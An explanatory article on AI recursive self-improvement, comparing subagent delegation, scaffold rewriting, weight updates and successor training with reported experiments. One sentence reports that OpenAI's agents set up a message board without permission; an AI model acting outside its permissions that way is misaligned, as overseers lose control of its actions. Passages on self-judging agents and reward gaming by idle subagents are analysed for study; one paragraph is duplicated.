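# Will AI self-improvement run through subagents or through changed weights?

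## What can change when an AI system improves itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better version of itself, which is then better at making the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965, and it stayed mostly a thought experiment for decades. Parts of it are now ordinary engineering. Language models revise their own outputs, rewrite the programs that surround them, and train on data they generated.

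An AI system can improve itself in two broad ways. It can run more copies of itself and rewrite the software that directs them, leaving the trained model unchanged, or it can change the trained model itself. People use "self-improvement" for both, which causes a lot of confusion because the two differ in cost, speed, how long a gain lasts, and how much of it an outside observer can read.

### The parts of a coding agent

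Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, a program that fixes bugs and adds features with little supervision, to get better at its job. What could it change?

The core of the AI system is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its responses depend on its weights, the numbers that scale and combine signals as they pass from input to output. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small current model, has about 27 billion weights. To train the network, a program shows it an example, measures how far its output fell short, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Running the finished model is called inference, and it ordinarily doesn't change the weights. Engineers call a model frozen when its weights stay fixed.

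A model on its own only answers prompts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone invokes it once without them. The software that supplies the loop is the scaffold, which many authors call the "harness". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. For the coding agent, these are its standing instructions, a file of notes about the company's codebase, the ability to edit files and run tests, and a loop that keeps calling the model until the tests pass.

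The control logic may also let the agent start subagents, which are separate runs of a model, each with its own instructions and part of the task. The agent that divides the task and combines the results is called the orchestrator. Subagents often run on the same weights as the orchestrator, so ten subagents can be ten conversations with one model.

Write $W$ for the weights and $C$ for the scaffold. The system is then

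$$S = (W, C)$$

and its behavior is a function of both, plus whatever material $x$ it has in front of it at the moment: $\pi_{W,C}(a \mid x)$, the probability that it takes action $a$. Ren and colleagues use the same two-part description and deliberately leave $x$ out of the agent. A half-finished plan or the current conversation can steer behavior a great deal, but it normally disappears when the task ends.

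*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's environment to the list of things that can change, and separately defines an "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) gives a rule for sorting components that is also useful for systems other than robots. A component belongs to the model or the scaffold if the system uses it while carrying out tasks, and to the improvement procedure if it serves only to produce or judge changes. So the tool the coding agent uses to run tests is part of the scaffold, while a hidden exam that decides whether a new version goes live is part of the improvement procedure.

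### Four kinds of change

| Change | System before and after | What persists after the run | Who or what makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running more subagents | (W, C) → (W, C) | The finished work, and nothing in the system | The orchestrator, within limits that C sets |
| Rewriting the scaffold | (W, C) → (W, C′) | Edited prompts, notes, tools or code | The agent, or another agent, by writing text and code |
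| Updating weights in place | (W, C) → (W + ΔW, C) | Altered numbers, for a session or for good | A training algorithm that works from the agent's own experience or output |
| Training a successor | (W, C) → (W\*, C\*) | A new model, with the code and data behind it | AI agents design, code or run the training; a training algorithm sets W\* |

When a coding agent runs more subagents on a hard bug, it might start fifty, each of which tries a different fix, and the orchestrator keeps one that passes. The company pays for more inference compute (computing power used to run a model) and gets a better fix, but the agent itself hasn't changed. This is not self-improvement as Ren and colleagues define it, because they require a durable change to the weights or the scaffold. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that keeping a better version of any output does not improve the agent unless something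 reusable has changed. The table still includes running more subagents because the agent can use those fifty runs to improve AI, and the result is then a change listed in another row.

Scaffold rewriting ranges from adding one sentence ("run the slow tests too") to adding a new search tool or a different way of dividing up work. A person can read each edit and undo it, which is why Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

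To update the weights in place, the company might collect transcripts of the agent's successful fixes and fine-tune the model on them. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. It changes the network's weights but not its architecture. A fine-tuned model saved to disk lasts until somebody replaces it. In test-time training, the weights are updated during deployment in response to the current query, and Chen and colleagues describe this update as lasting for a session.

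When the agent trains a successor, it writes the training code, prepares the data, and launches and debugs the run, and a new model then takes over. The successor's weights $W^*$ may differ in number from the agent's weights $W$, so there may be no $\Delta W$ that connects them. Training a successor is not always clearly distinct from updating in place, because a company can heavily fine-tune a copy of its old model and release it under a new name. A reasonable test is whether the working agent continues with altered weights or a different model takes over its job.

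The surveys mostly divide improvement into changes to $W$ and changes to $C$. Ren and colleagues distinguish foundation model improvement, which is slow and expensive but changes the agent's abilities broadly, from scaffolding improvement, which is faster, easier to reverse and more tied to its context. Chen and colleagues instead classify improvement by when it happens in the system's life. Their "deployment-time" category (393 papers) groups scaffold edits with test-time weight updates, and a separate category covers improvement in a distinct training phase (340 papers). This is a sensible way to organize a literature, but it doesn't show whether a change is made to something readable, which is the distinction that matters most here.

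### When a gain is recursive

If the rewritten scaffold raises the coding agent's score from 60% to 70%, the agent has become better at fixing bugs. This is recursive self-improvement only if the new agent is also better at improving coding agents. A tool for searching this one company's codebase, for example, might raise the score without helping the next round of self-revision. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that the best current agent will not necessarily produce the strongest descendants.

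Getting better at its main task probably helps a coding agent improve itself more than it helps most other agents, since editing a scaffold is itself a coding task. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) is based on the hope that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at editing itself, so that the gains compound.

Papers differ in what they require before calling self-improvement "recursive". *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised system for further work and improvement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) requires the change to reach the improvement process itself, such as the training pipeline or the verifiers (the tests or programs that score whether a change is good). *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires measurements showing that the successor achieves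 a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. Experimenters must also show that the producer contributed, by varying some part of it and observing that the production of the successor changes. This must hold over several generations.

That last standard is demanding, and it seems to be the right one, because it is the only one of these that would distinguish a process that feeds on itself from a long series of separate gains. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes experiments in the same spirit. Let $I$ be the improver, $K_0$ and $K_1$ its knowledge before and after some earlier repairs, $F$ a set of failures it has never met, and $J$ a score for the procedure it produces. One condition for recursion is

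$$J(I^{K_1}(F)) > J(I^{K_0}(F)),$$

which means that what the system learned from past repairs makes it better at new ones. A further condition is that the improver gets better at revising itself. To check, researchers can keep the original improver in place while everything else evolves, and see whether the self-revised improver beats it. If it doesn't, the system has improved and its ability to improve has not.

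*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports on AIDE², which proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days. Seven passed selection, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of a human-designed version. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, so this is clearly more than a one-off gain. The seven acceptances came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. That spacing does not suggest that the search sped up, though later improvements are presumably also harder to find. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the AIDE² researchers do not consider their improver's advantage over a strong baseline decisively settled.

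*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a separate survey with the same main title, reaches a similar conclusion about the published studies as a whole. Systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but the studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the most advanced work happens inside the leading AI companies, and outsiders can see only what those companies choose to publish.

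### Two questions about any improvement loop

*Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) sorts these cases using an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward. The classical scheme, generalized policy iteration, alternates between evaluating the current policy (the rule the system uses to choose actions) and improving it. The update rule and the standard of evaluation are both outside the learner. Yuan keeps this cycle but asks whether evaluation and improvement are each inside or outside the learner.

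Yuan distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary policy iteration by whether the improving mechanism is part of the agent, meaning that the agent's own modifiable components choose and make the changes. An engineer who reads the failure logs and rewrites a coding agent's prompts is outside the agent. So is a fixed training script that adjusts the weights every night, no matter how many nights it runs.

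Yuan distinguishes three kinds of system by whether the standard for judging the agent is grounded outside it: anchored, in goal drift and fully self-referential. A coding agent that must pass tests it cannot edit is anchored. One that writes its own tests and judges itself by them is close to fully self-referential. Goal drift lies between the two, where the standard shifts along with the agent it measures.

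In practice, the mechanism that does the improving can often be changed only in part. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* does not count as "self-improving" an earlier system in which one agent did the tasks and a separate one did the improving, and its own design uses a single agent for both. But even a single agent runs on a model, and that model may stay fixed. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* notes that STOP, a program that improves its own code, leaves its underlying language model unchanged. The mechanism that does the improving therefore consists of $W$ and part of $C$, and only the part in $C$ can be revised. Whether the fixed part eventually limits the process is much disputed.

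Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it shows recursive self-improvement, because definitions of the term differ. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that modify the criteria or machinery of improvement with no fixed external anchor. They call improvement against a fixed outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement", and they place nearly all of their 1,250 papers in that category. An agent that rewrites its own improvement code against a fixed exam would therefore count as recursive for Yuan but as bounded for Chen and colleagues.

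### From self-editing programs to neural networks

Good's original idea of self-improving AI was broader than the popular image of a program that improves its own source code. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all such activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads this as a feedback process in technological development, which need not involve one program rewriting itself. In the terms of the table, Good's machine trains successors.

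The idea of an AI that edits itself comes more from later work. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could generate, modify and test. Ren and colleagues recount the criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the outputs and removed the bad rules by hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a system that could alter its own architecture as well as learn new content.

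The purest version of self-improvement is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the parts that propose changes and search for proofs. It adopts a rewrite only when it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward, taking into account all possible later rewrites.

Neural networks don't fit this account, because their competence is stored in weights rather than in text they can read. The coding agent's weights are billions of decimals, with no readable instruction such as "check for off-by-one errors". A model can be a superb programmer and still have no evident way to work out which numbers to change to become a better one. Nobody can prove from the weights that a given change will improve the model, so modern systems test changes instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does for changes to a scaffold.

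The workable way to change weights is indirect. A person or a program collects examples, chooses a score and runs a training algorithm, which computes the change. Ren and colleagues draw the same distinction between two modes of self-reference. An agent can directly implement an improvement by editing its scaffold, or indirectly induce one by generating experience and judgments that an update rule turns into new weights.

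So the old picture survives in some places and fails in another. The agent can read and edit its scaffold. It can also read and edit the training code for its successor, which is ordinary software. The weights are the exception, and they hold much of the ability. (An older research line never relied on readable code: in the early 1990s Schmidhuber built networks that learned to modify their own fast-changing weights. Frontier language models do not come out of that line in any direct way, though Ren and colleagues argue that a model's adaptation to the text in front of it works much like a temporary weight change.)

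### Four hard cases

Suppose the coding agent fine-tunes a small model to review code and then calls it as a subagent. This resembles a scaffold rewrite in that the orchestrator's own weights are unchanged and the small model is one more tool it can call, but part of the system's behavior now depends on newly trained weights. It is clearest to let $W$ stand for the weights of every model that the system runs, so that the case counts as both a scaffold change (the new call) and a weight change (the new reviewer). It is also similar to successor training on a small scale, with the replacement confined to a single role. Anyone who inspected only the agent's code would see the new call but not what training had changed in the reviewer.

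If a thousand subagents write the training code for the next model, $(W, C)$ stays the same while they work, and what persists is $W^*$. This is successor training with subagents as the workforce, however many there are. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, is moving toward something like this. Chen and colleagues summarize an essay in which the company describes a spectrum from people writing all the code, through agents that delegate to other agents today, to agents that design and train their successors. As of May 2026, Claude reportedly wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, while choosing which research problems matter remained the bottleneck. On that account, people still supply part of the improving mechanism, so the answer to Yuan's question about the mechanism is only partly yes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly insists that any claim of autonomous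 self-improvement must specify how much human involvement remains, and where.

An agent can change how later runs behave, without changing its code or weights, by saving notes for them to read. These notes are part of $C$, as Ren and colleagues imply when they put memory in the scaffold. (Notes that the system deletes when the task ends are part of $x$.) *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Moon, 2026) describes a system that saves such notes. Each round starts a fresh session of a frozen model. An orchestrator tries several approaches with specialized agents, a verifier scores the work, and the system saves the lessons in memory files, reports and the code repository for the next round. On the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, every model with room to improve scored higher under AutoFyn than in its provider's own coding agent. A rerun without the notes would show how much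 they contributed, which this comparison can't do because it also changes the verifier and the division of labor.

Finally, one model might update the weights of another. *RSI-Env* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can work. In its "Teacher" configuration, a fixed outside improver keeps updating a target system. The target may improve a lot, but it never produces an update itself, so this is closer to ordinary training with an unusually capable trainer. In the "Self" configuration, the target is also the improver, and each accepted successor generates the next update. This distinction doesn't depend on who owns the two models or which computers they run on.

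### How the two pathways feed each other

The hard cases already suggest that subagents and changed weights are not strict rivals. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, built a method, MASS, that alternates between them on purpose. A single base model proposes workflows in which several agents play distinct roles, runs them, evaluates the results itself, and keeps the better workflows through an evolutionary search. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the transcripts of those runs. The improved model goes back to designing workflows. In symbols,

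$$(W_0, C_0) \rightarrow (W_0, C_1) \rightarrow (W_1, C_1) \rightarrow (W_1, C_2) \rightarrow (W_2, C_2).$$

After two such cycles with Qwen3.6-27B, performance per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times higher on four open-ended benchmarks. A student model trained on multi-agent transcripts also beat one trained on 1.4 times as many tokens of single-agent work. Lee and colleagues describe the framework as continuous, recursive bootstrapping, but two cycles are weak evidence that it is continuous, and a gain per token partly reflects more economical use of tokens. Still, the extra subagent runs seem to have produced something worth learning, which training then moved into the weights.

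Changing a model's weights can also make the scaffold around it more valuable. Liu and colleagues review several methods that train a model specifically to make better use of tools and memory. Ren and colleagues observe that the same skill can be stored in a prompt, a memory entry, a tool, the control logic or the weights, and a developer can try it in the scaffold, which takes fewer resources, before training it into the weights.

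This makes it hard to say which pathway deserves the credit for a gain. If a system goes from $(W_0, C_0)$ to $(W_1, C_1)$, the total can be split as

$$J(W_1, C_1) - J(W_0, C_0) = [J(W_1, C_0) - J(W_0, C_0)] + [J(W_1, C_1) - J(W_1, C_0)],$$

where the first bracket is the effect of new weights under the old scaffold and the second is the effect of the new scaffold on top of them. Swapping the scaffold first gives a different split whenever the two interact, and in a system like MASS they almost certainly do. A model trained on teamwork may look barely better when it works alone under $C_0$, so that nearly all the credit goes to the scaffold, even though the new scaffold would have done much less for the old weights. An honest comparison needs scores for all four combinations.

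## Delegating work to subagents

Delegation doesn't change the weights or the scaffold, so any gain must come from the extra inference compute and from how copies of the model divide the task. Researchers have now measured both well enough to say roughly which tasks benefit.

### One delegated task, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a search for the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while an orchestrator with subagents succeeded.

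The orchestrator begins by making a plan, which Anthropic's system saves to memory in case the job outgrows the context window (the most text a model can take in at once). It might then split the companies into batches of ten and start one subagent per batch. Each subagent gets a written brief that specifies which companies to cover, which sources to rely on and what form the answer should take. The subagent receives no other information about the job, so a vague brief leads to duplicated or missing work. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models orchestrate. To isolate this skill, it bars the main agent from using tools or answering anything itself. The main agent can only divide the task, create subagents, pick a model for each and combine their results.

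The subagents then run at the same time, each in its own context window. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlights Anthropic's point that subagents compress what they read. A subagent might read 100,000 tokens of web pages (a token is a word or part of a word) and return a 500-token summary. The orchestrator doesn't have to hold the pages in its own context window, but it also doesn't receive anything the summary leaves out.

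Next the orchestrator has to decide how far to trust the subagents' reports. *SearchSwarm* (2026) instructs the orchestrator to hand off the searching and keep the core reasoning, because subagents "may misread sources, draw stretched conclusions, or hedge over real gaps". *ArcticSwarm* (2026) puts some of the checking into the control code. A subagent that finishes its task returns to a pool and becomes a reviewer when it is next idle. After the orchestrator drafts a report, an audit looks for weak claims. If the audit finds at least two unverified claims or any contradicted claim, the code gives the orchestrator another turn, in which it can start new tasks.

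The last step is to merge the subagents' results. In the board-member example, this mostly means joining lists and removing duplicates, but in software it can mean reconciling several edits to the same file.

### Where the time and tokens go

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, counts elapsed time in "critical steps". If the work proceeds in stages $t = 1, \dots, T$, then

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( m_t + \max_i s_{i,t} \bigr),$$

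where $L$ is the number of critical steps, $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the number subagent $i$ takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

Suppose the orchestrator spends 5 steps planning and 5 merging, and four subagents take 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps. The critical path is 5 + 40 + 5 = 50 steps. One agent doing the same four jobs in turn would need 77. So the team finishes about a third sooner, but it takes 87 steps in total, and the company pays for all of them. Splitting the three short jobs further would save no time.

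Delegation uses extra tokens because each subagent reads its own brief and background material, the orchestrator reads every report, and reviewers repeat part of the work. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how token use changes with team size when agents build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose again, while the total kept climbing. These measurements don't show whether the larger teams built better applications.

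### Many tries at one problem

An orchestrator can also give every subagent the same task. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each of $k = 60$ copies of an agent independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$.

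The assumption that copies succeed or fail independently is weak, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose that no copy can solve 40% of tasks, and that the 5% chance applies to the rest. The expected share of tasks solved by at least one of 60 copies is then $0.6 \times 0.954 \approx 0.57$. Doubling the number of copies to 120 raises this to just under 60%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 60%.

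The orchestrator also has to find a fix that works. If each attempt at a bug fix has a 5% chance of working, sixty attempts would yield about three working fixes, but picking one of the sixty at random would still give only a 5% chance of getting one. A majority vote helps little when correct answers are this rare, so the orchestrator needs a fairly strict verifier. A test suite that passes every correct fix and 5% of wrong ones would pass about three of the 57 wrong fixes, so only about half of the fixes that pass would be correct. When all the attempts are wrong, the chance that at least one passes grows with the number of attempts, and for sixty it is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95% again.

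This is a large part of why the most impressive results from big groups of agents are in mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check a proof line by line. In other fields, people may have to do the checking. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents an area of optimization or physical science and told them to make progress, with a fresh agent reviewing every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in what they have checked so far, but it would take them months to fully review a few weeks of agent output.

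### Which tasks gain from division

Anthropic's 2025 account was influential because it reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. However, Anthropic also identified token use as the main driver of performance, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of token use. Willison also quotes Anthropic's admission that early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries.

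To separate the two, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept tools, prompts and the maximum number of reasoning rounds the same while comparing a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs a program simply joins, agents under an orchestrator ("centralized"), agents that debate as peers ("decentralized"), and a hybrid of the last two. They tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

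| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 (centralized) | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 0.318 | 0.347 (decentralized) | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | 0.629 | 0.664 (decentralized) | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.350 (independent) | +1.7% |
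| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 0.522 | 0.511 (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 (hybrid) | −39.1% |

Across all teams and benchmarks, the mean change was −0.3%. This average hides differences between tasks that are visible in the transcripts. On a financial question, one subagent can study regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and none needs the others' results to start. In PlanCraft, a single agent crafts a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the grid, and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and one to do the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and the messages between them used up effort needed for planning. Independent agents did worst on PlanCraft, with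 a change of −70%.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough, since their full statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in unseen configurations, and WorkBench is an exception in their own data. They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, while the share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

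The software row is probably the most relevant to self-improvement, since scaffolds and training scripts are software. No team beat a single agent in that row, but the evidence is weak because each configuration covered only 20 bugs, so a gap of 2% is less than one bug, and the models are more than a year old. Much AI research also consists of separate experiments, which can be split among agents more like the financial questions.

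Each configuration covered only 20 bugs, so a 2% gap is less than one bug, and the models are more than a year old. Much AI research also consists of separate experiments, which are easier to divide among subagents, more like the financial questions.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more tightly. They asked one agent and five team designs questions that require chaining several facts, and gave each the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 0.418 and the teams averaged between 0.333 and 0.388. At 10,000 tokens, the gap nearly closed, with the single agent at 0.426 and three of the five teams at 0.420 or above.

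Their explanation uses a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that team members pass along. If the messages are computed from $C$ alone, then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarizing can lose information about the answer and can never add any. The argument assumes that a single agent makes full use of its context, and the researchers tested what happens when it can't. When they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a team working in sequence did clearly better than the single agent. The inequality also doesn't cover a subagent that runs an experiment or opens a new document, because its report then contains something that was never in $C$. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools, so their result applies to pure reasoning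 and much less to research.

A physics experiment shows that teamwork can improve results when agents do make discoveries. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 tried to widen the energy gap that protects an exotic state of electrons from heat. A numerical program checked every candidate. On the first of two starting models, the best team widened the gap 10.8-fold, while six agents working alone widened it between 1.1-fold and 3.2-fold.

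In one team of 18 agents, which had no orchestrator and shared results on a message board, several agents contributed to the best solution. One found a 1.3-fold gain, another raised it to 2.4-fold, and a third combined ideas from six agents to reach 10.56-fold. The large gains required changing two kinds of term together, which the team did in 45% of its requests and isolated agents did in fewer than 1%. The repeated-tries formula leaves out this kind of incremental progress because it treats each try as a complete success or a complete failure. However, the comparison did not hold total token use equal. Each team member used fewer tokens than an isolated agent, but there were many more team members. A fairer test would give one isolated agent as many tokens as the whole team used.

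### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known case of delegation is the run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running at once proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in finite time under a smooth outside force. The proof took 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

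OpenAI reports that its staff divided the agents into groups of different sizes and let them send messages within their group. Staff planned this messaging, unlike the message board that OpenAI's agents set up without permission in July. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. Separate groups worked on other famous problems and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

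OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems, and put the Euler solution into their prompts. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. So people acted as the top-level orchestrator, at least in deciding where to put effort. OpenAI does not describe how the agents inside a group divided the work, or how many lines of attack failed.

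The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens. Across 10,000 agents, that averages roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have spent fairly little of their effort talking to each other. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the computing cost at several million dollars. The magazine also reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

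Nobody has reported how the Navier–Stokes run would have gone with 1,000 agents instead of 10,000, so we can't tell how much the number of agents contributed. Success clearly depends on more than the size of a run. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how an unreleased Claude model raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%. It used about sixty subagents and 31 million tokens, about one four-thousandth of the tokens in the Navier–Stokes run. When a further trained version of the model became available partway through the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI switched the agents to it, so even the most extreme example of delegation included a change of weights.

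### Models trained to delegate

Early orchestrators followed instructions that engineers wrote by hand. Developers now train orchestrators to delegate. Moonshot's method for Kimi K2.5 uses reinforcement learning to update the orchestrator's weights and keeps the subagents' weights frozen. Prompting Guide, a site that explains AI techniques, gives two reasons for freezing them. A correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did well, so it is unclear which ones to reward, and training all of them at once tends to be unstable.

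The reward has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. With that term alone, the orchestrator tends to fall into "serial collapse", where it does everything itself even though it could delegate. The first term counters this by rewarding it for starting subagents. The orchestrator could then collect reward by starting lots of subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards only subtasks that subagents finish. Both of these extra rewards shrink to zero as training goes on.

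Moonshot reports that K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and finish wide searches, which are nearly ideal for dividing among agents, up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* lists up to 300 subagents for the successor, K2.6, but the same maximum speed-up of 4.5 times. These are marketing maximums, but the critical-steps formula would predict no further speed-up if the slowest subagent and the orchestrator's own work already determined the total time.

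Training can also remove the orchestrator. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) fine-tunes three copies of a small model separately, one to search the web, one to open pages and one to find text in them. The three then bid for control of each step.

Skill at using subagents is therefore partly in $W$, even when an observer notices only the number of subagents. A company that puts a newly trained model into an old scaffold may get better delegation without changing any code. Kim and colleagues tested general-purpose models from 2025, so their results may understate what a model with this training can gain from a team.

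### Whether delegation counts as self-improvement

The best argument that delegating to subagents doesn't count as self-improvement is that nothing durable changes in the agent. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls this iteration, and by that standard even a run with 10,000 subagents is iteration. If an orchestrator saved a successful way of dividing proofs, it would acquire what Ren and colleagues call a skill, but saving it would be a change to the scaffold.

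The best argument on the other side is that a group of agents can improve even if no single agent does. In the Navier–Stokes run, later prompts included the agents' own result on the Euler equations and the insights that Codex collected, so the group was presumably better at the problem by the third day than on the first. If the system is the whole project, including its accumulated results, it improved while it worked. The same could happen when the problem is how to build better AI, and the people running that project may not care that each agent was as capable at the end as at the start.

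The first argument gives the better definition, because the second depends on someone keeping the results and passing them on. Suppose a company's agents spend a weekend finding a cheaper way to train models. The next weekend's subagents may be more capable if the company trains its next model that way and spends the savings on more training, but they will start where the last ones did if it files the report and changes nothing.

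## Rewriting the software around a fixed model

When subagents discover a better way of working, it helps later runs only if somebody saves it. Researchers have automated this step. An AI agent edits an agent's code, a program tests each edit, and the versions that do well become the starting point for further edits. The model's weights stay the same, so $(W, C)$ becomes $(W, C')$, then $(W, C'')$, and so on.

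### The edit, test and archive loop

Nearly all of these systems follow the same steps:

1. Score a starting agent on a set of tasks and put it in an archive.
2. Choose a version from the archive as the parent.
3. Have an agent read the parent's code and the logs of its failures, and write an edit.
4. Run the edited version on the tasks and score it.
5. Keep it if it passes some test, and otherwise discard it.
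6. Return to step 2 until the money or time runs out.

For a long time, step 3 was the obstacle. Ren and colleagues recount that earlier systems had to search through assembly-like code or raw network weights, where useful changes are very rare. A language model can propose edits that often run and sometimes help. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch apply much the same loop to other programs, including code that trains models.

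STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs. The program then tries to improve its own code, and a new version counts as better if it produces better solutions to other tasks. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS (2024), a "meta-agent" writes new agents and learns from their scores, but its own code stays the same. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* notes that ADAS edits only one function of each agent, while its own agent can edit its whole codebase.

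*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single agent to do the tasks and edit the code, and relies on gains in coding carrying over to self-editing. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption fails outside coding, since getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also needs a handwritten step to decide what to improve next. A hyperagent puts the part that does tasks and the part that makes edits into one program, and either part can change.

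*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the editor fixed and gives it much more to read. The editor, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, can search the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. On a text classification task, the median version scored 34.6% when the editor saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the full logs. An editor apparently needs to see how a version failed, which summaries tend to leave out.

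| System | What the loop may edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improving program | The model, the tasks and the scoring |
| ADAS | One function of the task agent | The meta-agent, the model and the benchmark |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's codebase | The model, the step that proposes improvements, the choice of parents and the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the agent that edits it | The model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
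| Meta-Harness | A one-file program around the model | The editor, the model and a hidden test set |
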